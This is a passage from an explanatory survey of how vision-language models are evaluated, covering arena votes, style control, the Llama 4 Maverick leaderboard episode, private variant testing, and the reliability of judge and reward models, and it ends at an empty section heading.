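A vision-language model usually starts with a language model that already writes well, so it may have learned to write poorly during visual training. Zhao and colleagues found that models scored lower on text-only preference tests after this training than the language models they were built from. Adding better text-only examples to the training data did not fix their replies about images. Learning to answer text questions well evidently doesn't automatically improve the writing in answers about pictures, so some of the training examples with pictures need to be well written too.

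Fang and colleagues replaced the images in their creative test with descriptions by GPT-4o to separate writing ability from visual ability. They gave the same descriptions to each vision-language model and to the corresponding language model without visual training. The last column gives the vision-language model's score with the actual images.

| Vision-language model | Language model, descriptions | Vision-language model, descriptions | Vision-language model, images |
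|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.8 | −4.1 | −5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −19.2 | −27.5 | −29.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | −22.2 | −28.7 | −25.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −19.2 | −36.6 | −34.8 |

All four vision-language models scored 5 to 17 points lower than the language models. Switching from descriptions to real images changed the scores by less than 4 points, and two of the models did slightly better with the images. For these models, most of the loss therefore came from how they handled text rather than images. The comparison can't show that training on visual examples caused the loss, because developers often change other parts of the training at the same time.

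Fang and colleagues suggest two causes: the training answers are too similar in length, and few of the examples combine images with creative writing. A related explanation is that the answers are written differently from how the language model itself writes. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) tested this by rewriting each model's training answers, in one version to match that model's own manner of writing and in another to match a different model's.

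LLaVA-7B's score on open-ended questions about images rose from 63.4 to 67.5 when the training answers were rewritten in its own style, but only to 63.8 when they were rewritten in another model's style. This makes it unlikely that rewriting helped merely by cleaning up the data. Scores on two text-only preference tests also rose for every model. The gain on GQA, a short-answer test, was smaller, from 62.0 to 62.9. Correct training answers can therefore still do some damage if learning to imitate them makes the model write less well.

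More recent models show that developers can limit the loss. The Qwen team kept text-only data in Qwen3-VL's training and changed how the training balances text against images. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists a score of 64.7 for the 32-billion-parameter model on Arena-Hard v2, a text-only test that uses a judge model, against 37.4 for the text-only Qwen3-32B. This comparison overstates the benefit of visual training because the vision-language model also had several months of other improvements. The smaller Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 58.5, while a newer text-only model of the same size scored 69.0.

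The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) is more encouraging. It finds that a model of the same size that also handles sound and video performs about as well on text as that newer text-only model. Visual training can therefore reduce writing quality but does not have to, and developers need to check for a loss with tests other than image accuracy.

### Conversations of more than one turn

Human votes also largely fail to measure how well models hold a conversation, since most arena conversations are very short. *MultiVerse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 647 conversations about images, nearly all with four turns. For each conversation, GPT-4o invented a character with a goal and wrote both sides, making each question harder than the last. People then removed 192 of the original 839 conversations because they were unnatural, contained wrong answers or didn't need the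 image.

GPT-4o scored highest of 18 models, with an average just under 50. Lee and colleagues score each reply by multiplying the share of checklist items it satisfies by a quality grade out of 100, so a reply that meets 70% of the items and gets a grade of 70 scores only 49. GPT-4o's average therefore doesn't mean that it failed half the conversations. GPT-4o also wrote the reference answers and did the grading, which makes its first place hard to interpret.

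In the main test, each model saw GPT-4o's replies to the previous questions instead of its own. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 9.1 on the first turn to 31.8 on the fourth, even though the questions got harder, apparently because it could copy the pattern of GPT-4o's good replies. Scores generally fell when models had to continue from their own replies, and the largest reported drop was 44.6%, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

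That drop could mean that the model built on its own mistakes, or that its style moved further from GPT-4o's. Lee and colleagues suggest the second explanation for the unusually large drops in Qwen's models. A single-turn test would not detect either problem.

*ChartEditBench* (2026) gives clearer evidence that mistakes build up. Each model edits a chart over five turns, so an error in one edit can affect later ones. Every model scored lower on the last turn than on the first. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 2.46 to 1.97, and InternVL3-1B from 1.62 to 1.09. The weaker model lost a larger share of its score (33% against 20%), but both lost about half a point.

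Instruction following stayed fairly stable over the five turns, but in later turns the models were editing a chart that earlier errors had damaged. Someone who tested only the first edit would overestimate how useful the models are for a longer job.

### When the better reply depends on the person

Each row of the electricity-bill table is based on the assumption that one reply is better, but people can reasonably disagree about which. Suppose 60% of voters always prefer a short reply and 40% always prefer a detailed one. If two models differ only in length, the one with shorter replies wins 60% of the votes and ranks higher, but the more detailed one is still the better choice for 40% of users.

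The same person can also want different things in different situations. *CUPID* (2025), a test for text models, defines a contextual preference as a requirement that a user has only when a particular person, place, tool or activity is involved. One of its examples is a preference for instructions in small numbered steps, with a check after each major section. A cook might want that format when repairing an oven but dislike it in a recipe.

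In *A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models*, Gao, Hadfield-Menell and Ma (2026) tested whether models can act on a preference that the user states. One person may want books arranged by color and another by title, and some preferences, such as those related to allergies, can be serious. Each test question has an image, a stated preference, a question about what to do and four possible actions. In a second version, the answers refer to objects by lettered boxes drawn on the image, which makes the questions harder to answer without using the image.

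GPT-5 mini wrote the questions, reviewed them and revised those with faults. Gao and colleagues then showed each of 84 ordinary questions and 44 with boxes to five human raters. The raters chose the action that best fitted the stated preference, or "other" if the question was faulty or had no single right answer. The team kept the 76 ordinary questions and 36 boxed ones on which a majority chose the same action. The table gives accuracy separately for typical preferences and unusual ones.

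| Model | Ordinary, typical (37) | Ordinary, unusual (39) | Boxes, typical (16) | Boxes, unusual (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 91.9% | 97.4% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 92.3% | 68.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 91.9% | 89.7% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.7% | 84.6% | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 40.5% | 46.2% | 56.3% | 40.0% |

The best models did at least as well on unusual preferences as on typical ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that the unusual preferences were more detailed and so pointed more clearly to one answer. The raters also found the questions with unusual preferences slightly easier. High scores on these questions are weak evidence that a model can adapt to unusual people, since it may only have had to match the wording of the preference to one of the options.

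The differences between the leading models are small too. GPT-5 mini, which wrote the questions, beat GPT-4.1 by two ordinary questions and one boxed question. The dataset still shows that researchers can test personal preferences with a program that checks answers, if the question states the preference and people agree on what would satisfy it.

This format turns preference back into a short-answer question, so it leaves out much of the difficulty. Users who want brief replies rarely say so at the start, and may complain only after the third long one. *CUPID* tests whether a model can infer a preference from earlier interactions of this kind, but its conversations contain no images.

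## What votes reward besides a better answer

Voters notice many qualities that closed-answer benchmarks miss, but they also respond to features that don't make a reply better. Suppose someone photographs a bus timetable and asks which buses reach the hospital before nine. The reply is correct if its times match the timetable. Its presentation is useful if the layout helps the user, as a short list of times would help someone at the stop. Mere style is anything that changes the look or tone without helping, such as a cheerful greeting or a heading over two lines of text.

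Whether a feature of an answer counts as presentation or style depends on the task. A heading that is pointless above two bus times may be useful in a long comparison of routes.

### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

Chatbot Arena's operators tried to separate style from strength by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced this method, called style control, for text conversations, and Chou and colleagues applied it to images. The chance that the left reply wins becomes

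P(left wins) = σ( β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + … )

As before, β is a model's strength and σ turns the total into a probability. Each z is the difference between the two replies in one style feature, which is either length in tokens or the number of headings, bold phrases or lists. Each γ is that feature's weight, which is the same for every model. As with the left-hand advantage, the regression estimates the weights along with the strengths, so a model gets less credit for wins that its longer replies would predict.

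For length, the calculation starts from the difference divided by the sum:

(length_left − length_right) / (length_left + length_right)

On this measure, replies of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 and replies of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although both gaps are 20 tokens. The result is then put on a common scale with the other features, so one unit does not correspond to a fixed number of words.

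In VisionArena's 2024 votes, the weight for length was 0.27 overall. If two models are equally strong and their replies match in every other feature, the reply that is one unit longer wins with probability σ(0.27), or about 57%. This advantage equals 47 Elo points, slightly more than the gap between first and tenth place on the vision leaderboard in March 2026. The table shows how the weight varied with the question.

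| Type of question | Weight for length | Wins for a reply one unit longer | "Both bad" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 0.46 | 61% | 11% |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | 59% | 14% |
| Humor | 0.30 | 57% | 18% |
| Reading text in the image | 0.25 | 56% | 21% |
| Code | 0.20 | 55% | 29% |
| Homework | 0.19 | 55% | 31% |

Length mattered most where voters seldom rejected both replies. Chou and colleagues suspect that most models can describe the main contents of a picture, so people who see two acceptable captions choose by style. With homework, at least one reply is often plainly wrong, so voters can choose by something other than style. Questions that ask the model to identify something don't fit the pattern. They had the lowest weight for length (0.17), though voters rejected both replies about a quarter of the time.

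Formatting had little effect on these votes, with overall weights of 0.05 for bold text, −0.02 for lists and −0.01 for headings. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang also found that length was the dominant factor in text conversations.

Controlling for style lowered InternVL2, Reka Flash and LLaVA 1.6 in most categories and raised Claude 3 Haiku and MiniCPM. The order changed most for captions, humor and questions in Vietnamese. On a separate set of 500 questions, InternVL2-26B's replies averaged 515 tokens, compared with 316 for GPT-4o and 155 for Claude 3 Haiku. Chou and colleagues raise the possibility of "preference hacking", meaning that developers trained some models to write long or attractively formatted replies to win votes. Long replies alone are weak evidence of that intention. They also don't guarantee success, since InternVL2-4B averaged 421 tokens and still came last of 16 models when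 a judge model scored the same replies.

### When length is information

A serious objection to controlling for length is that it can remove part of the quality the vote was meant to measure. Someone who asks for a detailed description wants details, which take more words, so longer captions may win because they cover more of the picture.

The best evidence for the objection comes from *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025), which collected 6,522 comparisons of detailed captions. The annotators were graduate students trained for the task, and they spent an average of 142 seconds on each pair. They had instructions to judge precision and coverage, penalize hallucinations strictly and disregard length, except that a noticeably overlong caption should lose to one of similar quality.

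The annotators were instructed to ignore length, but a rule that favors the longer caption still matched 58.5% of their verdicts, counting ties. Two annotators agreed with each other 68.3% of the time, so the rule came within ten points of human agreement without using the image. The annotators may have favored length despite the instructions, but it is at least as likely that longer captions often contained more of what mattered.

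Style control lowered InternVL2-26B's rank in VisionArena, yet it was the strongest open model in *CapArena*, where annotators were supposed to disregard style. Cheng and colleagues credit its unusually large image encoder. The two studies used different questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but it would probably be wrong to dismiss InternVL2's captions as merely wordy.

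Caption length is still a poor substitute for human judgment. When Cheng and colleagues ranked all the models by a rule that prefers the longer caption, the ranking correlated at only 0.71 with the human one, because the rule consistently overrated some models and underrated others. On pairs of closely matched models, the rule agreed with the annotators just 52% of the time.

Style control can be defended as a narrower comparison that estimates how the models would perform if their replies had the same length and formatting. Suppose model A writes captions one unit longer than model B's and wins 60% of their contests, a lead of 70 points. With the overall weight of 0.27, A's expected share falls to 53%. With the caption weight of 0.46, it falls to 49%, and B moves ahead. The 60% matters to a user who will read whatever the model writes, while the adjusted result matters more to a developer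 who plans to limit replies to two sentences. Arena publishes its vision leaderboard with and without style control, so readers can see how much a model's rank depends on the correction.

The method can't establish why longer replies win. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that something else may raise both length and quality, such as a worked explanation of a reasoning problem. The regression estimates the weight for length by comparing contests with different gaps in length between the two replies. If a model writes more when it has more to say, that weight includes the value of the additional content, so adjusting for length takes too much off the score of every model that habitually writes long replies.

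Specificity, which Chou and colleagues measure as the number of named people, places and things in a reply, can be hard to classify as style or substance. Its weight was 0.13 overall and 0.25 for questions that ask what something is. Users who ask those questions want a name, so treating names as style would penalize models for answering.

A randomized experiment could show whether voters reward length itself. Researchers would write a short and a long version of the same reply with identical facts, then show each voter one of them at random. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that wordier, more hedged replies can score higher even when the visual content is the same, but the raters in that test were judge models, not people.

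### Mistakes that voters don't notice

With or without style control, a false statement loses a model votes only if people notice it. In *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a collection of about 104,000 caption sentences labeled as correct or incorrect, 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences contained an error. If errors were independent, a ten-sentence caption would contain at least one error 49% of the time (1 − 0.935¹⁰). Longer captions provide more information but also more chances for error, and voters in 2024 tended to prefer them.

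These errors are also hard to notice. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found very few hallucinations in recent models' descriptions of scenes, but it counted only objects that weren't in the picture as hallucinations. The mistakes in *HalDec-Bench* more often concern a color, a texture or how two objects relate. A voter would notice an invented dog much sooner than a wrong collar color.

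A laboratory study suggests that readers' brains may respond little to errors they miss. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded electrical brain activity in 27 people as they read text from a vision-language model. Responses to hallucinated and accurate words differed only when the reader recognized the hallucination. The researchers think that fluent, plausible text weakens the brain's usual reaction to a conflict. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small response, but it doesn't support the hope that voters sense errors they can't identify.

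Seeing two replies side by side may help voters notice errors. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) found that blind and low-vision users identified unreliable claims 4.9 times as well when they got several varied descriptions instead of one. An arena voter has a similar advantage over someone who uses a single model, because a disagreement between the replies is a reason to look again. But the disagreement doesn't show which reply is wrong, and there is none if both models make the same mistake.

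None of these studies asked people to choose between an accurate reply and a more detailed one with an error in it, so the effect on votes can only be inferred. Suppose a longer caption contains an error and wins 61% of the time when the voter misses it but only 20% when the voter spots it (the 20% is invented). The caption then wins more than half its contests unless at least 27% of voters spot the error. That many voters would probably spot a wrong number in a large heading, but it seems doubtful that they would spot a wrong collar color.

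Arenas could measure how easily people catch each model's errors. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), ten participants judged 100 hallucinated sentences from each of three versions of one model, mixed with a few accurate sentences. The researchers recorded the share of errors that participants caught and how long the judgments took. Similar tests of the models on a leaderboard would show which models' mistakes voters are most likely to overlook.

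### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

If voters like long, friendly replies, a developer can train a model to write them. In the best-known case, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which accepts images as well as text, in April 2025 and promoted its high ranking on the arena's text leaderboard. The ranking belonged to a different version, which Meta called an experimental chat version.

According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), an unreleased version of Llama 4 ranked second on the leaderboard, or fifth with style control. The leaderboard's operator published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, in which its replies were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when the operator tested it.

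Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which the operator wrote that Meta should have disclosed customizing the model "to optimize for human preference". Meta denied a separate allegation that it had trained on test questions. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of 101 models at launch on an index of benchmark results, so it was not a weak model. However, anyone who chose it for its arena rank got a model that voters liked much less than the customized version that had earned the rank.

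The episode also shows a limit of style control. Correcting for length and formatting moved the experimental version down only three places, while the released version was 30 places lower. The tuning must have changed something the correction didn't cover, perhaps tone and perhaps content as well. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the method to emojis and five levels of tone, from very negative to very positive. But they warn that a positive tone may itself go with better answers, which is the same problem that arises with length.

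### Private tests and unequal data

Developers can also gain from choosing which version to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the vision leaderboard before Llama 4. Google had tested ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had tested none. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but their argument doesn't depend on trusting their motives.

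Every arena score is partly luck, so a developer that publishes only its best result tends to overstate how good its model is. Suppose a developer submits 16 identical copies of a model and each collects 1,000 votes. By the rough formula for margins of error, each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The highest of 16 random draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best copy would appear about 19 points better than it is. That is more than the 14 points that separated first place from fourth on the vision leaderboard in March 2026.

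Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, Cohere's vision-language model, to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the scores are not evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism that a developer could publish whichever score happened to be higher.

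Arena has the better case on the size of the advantage, though. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures from its simulation, about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated an advantage of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, falling towards zero as new votes come in. The rough formula gives 14 points for the same case, so Arena's figure is plausible for identical variants, but real variants differ. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097. A developer that can try both learns which one arena voters prefer, and new votes would not remove that advantage.

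The two sides also disputed who benefits from the arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. Arena objected to a figure of under 9% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Most of this disagreement is about what counts as open. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding the 29.7% for models with openly available weights gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

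Access to the data matters because developers can train on it. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small text model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% arena data. Its win rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena questions, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena fairly objected that a judge model, not voters, had decided those comparisons. The experiment also included no images.

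Chou and colleagues provide similar evidence for images, although they present it as a benefit of their data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B on 100,000 arena conversations and compared the resulting model with Meta's own version, which had more than three million training examples.

| Test | Meta's version | Trained on arena conversations |
|---|---|---|
| WildVision-Bench (open-ended, with a judge model) | 47.2 | 56.9 |
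| MMMU (college subjects) | 50.7 | 43.0 |
| HallusionBench (hallucinations and visual illusions) | 48.6 | 45.2 |

The judge preferred the replies of the model trained on arena conversations to those of Meta's version, even though the arena-trained model was less accurate on two demanding tests. It scored slightly higher on MME, a broader test of perception and reasoning. Its lower accuracy on the other two may be due to having had much less training, so the results don't prove that arena data makes models less accurate. They do suggest that a developer can improve a model's results on preference tests without a matching gain in accuracy.

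### What the operator has changed

Arena has tightened its rules since the Llama 4 episode and the audit. It first promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Its policy dated April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, drops the ten-variant threshold. A score from anonymous testing now stays preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. A developer that gives the public early access to a model through the arena must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, which meets one of Singh and colleagues' demands.

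Arena has not met other demands. Its policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants privately, with no fixed limit. Only the developers receive the scores, and they don't have to publish those of the variants they reject. Arena also gives them conversations from these tests to help them improve their models.

LMArena, which operates the site, doesn't regard this as a flaw. It wrote in its introduction to the site that it is a good thing when private testing and data help developers suit millions of people's preferences. That is reasonable for jokes and stories, since the reader's enjoyment is much of the point. It is less reasonable for the bus timetable, because a developer could win votes by making the wrong times easier to read.

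## Models as judges in place of voters

Models can easily win arena votes with style, and the votes are also slow to collect. A developer comparing ten versions of a model can't wait days or weeks for each to gather enough votes, so many tests use a judge model instead. The judge's choices are useful only if they predict what people would choose, and researchers have several ways to check this.

### Scores from verdicts against an anchor

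Chou and colleagues built VisionArena-Bench from 500 of their arena's questions. To choose them, they kept single-turn English conversations, grouped them by topic and drew evenly from the groups. Comparing 16 models in every pairing would take 120 comparisons per question. The judge, GPT-4o, instead compares each model only with an anchor model, GPT-4 Turbo, whose replies never change. This takes 15 comparisons per question.

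GPT-4o is prompted to write its own answer first, compare both replies with it and correct any mistakes. It must then consider whether each reply is helpful, relevant and concise, and whether anything important is missing. It ends with one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one reply, through a tie, to "significantly better" for the other. A second run swaps the two replies, so that neither model benefits from being shown first.

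WildVision-Bench, the 500-question test by Lu and colleagues, works similarly but uses Claude 3 Sonnet as its anchor. It summarizes the verdicts in two ways:

win rate = (much better + better) / all verdicts

reward = (100 × much better + 50 × better − 50 × worse − 100 × much worse) / all verdicts

MM-AlignBench, which Zhao and colleagues introduced with OmniAlign-V, uses the same scores. On its 252 questions, Qwen2-VL-72B's replies were much better than the anchor's 43 times, better 112 times, tied 15 times, worse 75 times and much worse 7 times. The win rate is 155/252, or 61.5%. The reward is (4,300 + 5,600 − 3,750 − 700)/252, or +21.6.

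The win rate counts a tie as a loss. If each tie counted as half a win, as in most arena rankings, Qwen2-VL-72B's win rate would be 64.5%. Unlike the win rate, the reward depends on how badly a model loses, so the two can rank models differently. These four models are from WildVision-Bench.

| Model | Much better | Better | Tie | Worse | Much worse | Win rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
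| Claude 3 Opus | 103 | 162 | 48 | 141 | 46 | 53.0% | +13.5 |
| Yi-VL-Plus | 98 | 166 | 29 | 124 | 83 | 52.8% | +7.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 59 | 119 | 17 | 161 | 144 | 35.6% | −21.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 54 | 99 | 47 | 228 | 72 | 30.6% | −16.5 |

DeepSeek-VL won more often than Haiku but has the lower reward, because nearly half of its defeats were heavy. Voters on WildVision-Arena put Haiku slightly ahead, by 23 points, as the reward does. One pair of models isn't enough to show that the reward is the better measure, but reporting only the win rate hides this kind of difference.

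The choice of anchor matters too. Chou and colleagues scored the same 16 models against two anchors, on a scale where the anchor itself gets 50. With GPT-4 Turbo as the anchor, the top four models scored from 54.5 to 67.7. With the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet, they scored from 83.5 to 87.6, a range of only four points, and the first two changed places. Strong models beat a weak anchor nearly every time, so those contests give little information about which is best. The correlation with the arena's ranking didn't change, so the anchor affected the gaps between models much more than their order.

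### Agreement on replies and on the order of models

Researchers can check a judge against people in two ways. They can count how often it picks the same reply as a person did, or they can rank the models by the judge's verdicts and compare that order with the one from human votes. A judge can do well on one check and badly on the other.

A judge model can agree with people more often than another judge does and still rank models wrongly, if its errors favor one model. Suppose people prefer model A's reply to model B's in 60 of 100 contests. One judge matches them in 70 contests, and its errors are random. It picks A in 42 of the 60 contests that A won and 12 of the 40 that B won, for a total of 54, so A stays ahead. Another judge matches people in 80 contests, but all 20 of its errors favor B, perhaps because B writes longer replies. It picks A only 40 times and ranks B first.

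*CapArena*, with its 6,522 human comparisons of detailed captions, is the best test of this for images. Cheng and colleagues first asked annotators to score single captions from 1 to 5, but most captions covered the main content and the scores were inconsistent. They then had annotators compare pairs instead, with ties allowed. Annotators had to reward captions for saying what mattered as well as for accuracy, so "an otter" beats "a small animal" even when both are correct. The guidelines suggested imagining that a person with impaired sight had asked for the description, and considering what picture the caption would bring to mind.

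Cheng and colleagues then applied automatic methods to the same pairs. Several are older metrics that compare a caption with one written by a person. BLEU-4 counts shared runs of words, and METEOR also matches synonyms and different forms of a word. CLIPScore uses no human caption and instead compares numerical representations of the caption and the image. VDC-Score turns the human caption into questions and checks whether the model's caption answers them. For the last column, the team took each method in turn, replaced every human verdict with that method's verdict, and ranked the 14 models again.

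| Method | Same verdict as the annotator | Rank correlation for models |
|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 68.3% | |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o with a human caption to consult | 62.7% | 0.94 |
| LLaVA-OneVision as judge | 60.6% | 0.92 |
| Longer caption wins | 58.5% | 0.71 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.79 |
| VDC-Score | 55.7% | 0.89 |
| BLEU-4 | 47.4% | 0.42 |
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.57 |

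METEOR agreed with annotators on more pairs than VDC-Score did, yet ranked the models less accurately because, as in the invented example, its errors favored particular models. Cheng and colleagues compared each model's win rate under a method with its win rate among people. METEOR's win rates were off by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also disagreed with people on more than a third of the pairs, but its errors were spread more evenly across models, so more of them canceled out.

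METEOR's failure is only relative. With 14 models, its observed correlation of 0.79 could come from a true correlation of about 0.4 to 0.9. In another comparison, on captions from a standard benchmark, its ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the human one. CLIPScore failed much more clearly, ranking the models in roughly the reverse of the human order. It was popular for captions of about ten words, but a developer who kept using it for paragraphs would have chosen the worse models.

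GPT-4o's agreement with annotators fell from 74% when the two models were far apart to 56% when they were close. Agreement between annotators fell about as much, from 81% to 62%, so most of GPT-4o's decline probably came from the pairs being harder to tell apart.

In *CapArena*, Cheng and colleagues also compared the human ranking with POPE, a cheaper closed-answer test of whether particular objects are present. They concluded that POPE "lacks discriminative capacity for detailed captioning". Their annotators often preferred one caption because it described a posture or a position correctly. In one pair, Qwen2-VL-72B wrote that a kitten was standing on its hind legs to take a stick from a dog, when the kitten was leaping at the dog's face. Both captions mention a kitten and a dog, so a test of which objects are present would miss the mistake.

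The team turned its best method into an automatic test, CapArena-Auto, which costs about $4 per model. It has 600 images and three anchors of different strengths, and GPT-4o judges each contest with a human caption for reference. A model gains one point for a win, loses one for a defeat and gets nothing for a tie. Cheng and colleagues report a "94.3% correlation" with the human ranking, which is a rank correlation of 0.943, not the share of judgments on which GPT-4o agrees with people. By Kendall's measure, the test reverses the human order for about eight of the 91 pairs of models.

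### One benchmark, two arenas

A correlation with human votes also depends on who voted. WildVision-Bench had a correlation of 0.94 with WildVision-Arena, which supplied its questions. Chou and colleagues then compared WildVision-Bench with Chatbot Arena's vision leaderboard of October 23, 2024, using 16 models.

| Benchmark | Source of questions | Compared with | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
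| WildVision-Bench | WildVision-Arena | WildVision-Arena | 0.94 |
| WildVision-Bench | WildVision-Arena | Chatbot Arena | 0.80 |
| VisionArena-Bench | Chatbot Arena | Chatbot Arena | 0.97 |

Chou and colleagues present the last two rows as evidence that VisionArena-Bench is the better benchmark. WildVision-Bench reversed Chatbot Arena's order for about 18 of the 120 pairs of models, and VisionArena-Bench did so for about six. That is a real advantage for a developer who wants to predict a model's place on Chatbot Arena.

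This result is weaker evidence that VisionArena-Bench predicts human preference in general, because each benchmark did best against the arena its questions came from. If an arena's users upload a lot of homework, for example, a model that is good at homework will do well both in the votes and on any test sampled from those conversations. So the test reflects the arena's mix of tasks as well as its users' judgment. The choice of anchor doesn't explain the difference, since VisionArena-Bench did equally well with WildVision-Bench's anchor.

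Comparing VisionArena-Bench with WildVision-Arena's ranking would test for a home advantage, but Chou and colleagues compare both benchmarks only with Chatbot Arena. If VisionArena-Bench's correlation also fell to about 0.8 against WildVision-Arena, the home advantage would explain most of its lead. If it stayed above 0.9, there would be good reason to think VisionArena-Bench is the better benchmark. The correlation also depends on which models are included. WildVision-Bench's 0.94 covers models from GPT-4o down to InstructBLIP-7B, which beat the anchor on only 7.8% of questions, and a high correlation is easier to get across such a wide range.

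CapArena-Auto has a similar advantage, since its images come from the same collection of photographs as those in the human comparisons. A correlation above 0.9 is therefore good evidence that a judge can replace further votes of the same kind. For other users or other tasks, a correlation of 0.8 is probably more realistic, though that figure comes from a single comparison.

### How often judges choose the right reply

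Agreement on single replies matters most when developers use a judge in training, because each verdict changes the model and errors can't cancel out in a final ranking. In an early check, Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4V pairs of replies from their arena. When users had voted for the left or right reply, GPT-4V chose the same one about 78% of the time. When it could also choose a tie or "both bad", agreement fell to 57%, and it was particularly poor at recognizing when both replies were bad.

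The 78% may be close to the limit, since users and experts on that site agreed only 72.5% of the time. Researchers need pairs with more reliable labels to find out whether judges are good or just match a noisy crowd.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 such pairs. For long replies, three paid experts marked each reply as correct or incorrect and chose the better one, and the team dropped pairs without a clear majority. Pairs with exactly one correct reply went into a test of correctness, and the rest went into a test of preference. For knowledge and mathematics, the team had a single model answer each question ten times and paired a right answer with a wrong one, so that a judge couldn't tell them apart by different models' styles.

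Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with 72.0% overall, and GPT-4o scored 71.5%. Random choice would score 50%. The table gives the highest score in each area.

| Area | Pairs | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 508 | 94.5% |
| Short visual questions | 1,200 | 87.2% |
| College-level knowledge | 630 | 73.9% |
| Preference between long replies | 654 | 69.0% |
| Mathematics | 514 | 68.9% |
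| Code | 582 | 65.1% |
| Correctness of long replies | 623 | 63.5% |
| Hateful memes | 500 | 60.6% |

The overall figure is a weak measure of preference because only one pair in eight tests it. Judges did much better on short visual questions, where choosing between a right and a wrong answer amounts to answering the question. Judges are least needed on these questions, since a program with an answer key could mark them.

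More surprisingly, the two rows on long replies show that all eight models Yasunaga and colleagues tested were better at predicting which reply people preferred than at telling which one was correct. The gap was about four to six percentage points for the three leading judges. The two sets contain different pairs, so the correctness set may just be harder. But if the result holds more widely, a model that replaces voters will be better at reproducing their preferences than at catching errors they miss.

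Developers have since trained models specifically for this work. The simplest kind of reward model gives each reply a single number, r, and training lowers

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with strengths for replies instead of models. If the preferred reply's reward is higher by 1, the formula gives it a 73% chance of winning. Other reward models write out their reasoning before choosing. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of reward model on Multimodal RewardBench and on VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,247 pairs about general questions, hallucination and reasoning.

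| Kind of judge | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Names the better reply, no extra training | 64.4% | 53.1% |
| Names the better reply, fine-tuned | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| Gives each reply one number | 64.5% | 75.6% |
| Reasons first, with reinforcement learning | 82.2% | 71.4% |

Fine-tuning raised the judge's score by 20 points on VL-RewardBench, so an ordinary vision-language model is not automatically a good judge. The best kind of judge depends on the benchmark. The model that reasons before judging led by a wide margin on Multimodal RewardBench, mainly because the model that gives a single number did no better than chance on code and worse than chance on social bias. On VL-RewardBench, the single-number model scored higher than the reasoning one.

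Scores have continued to rise. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.5% on VL-RewardBench, against 82.2% for BaseReward's final model. That lead is about 16 pairs and could be chance. The lead in average score over three benchmarks is more convincing, at 80.5% against 75.2%, but a judge that averages 80.5% still chooses the wrong reply about one time in five.

### Errors that judges overlook

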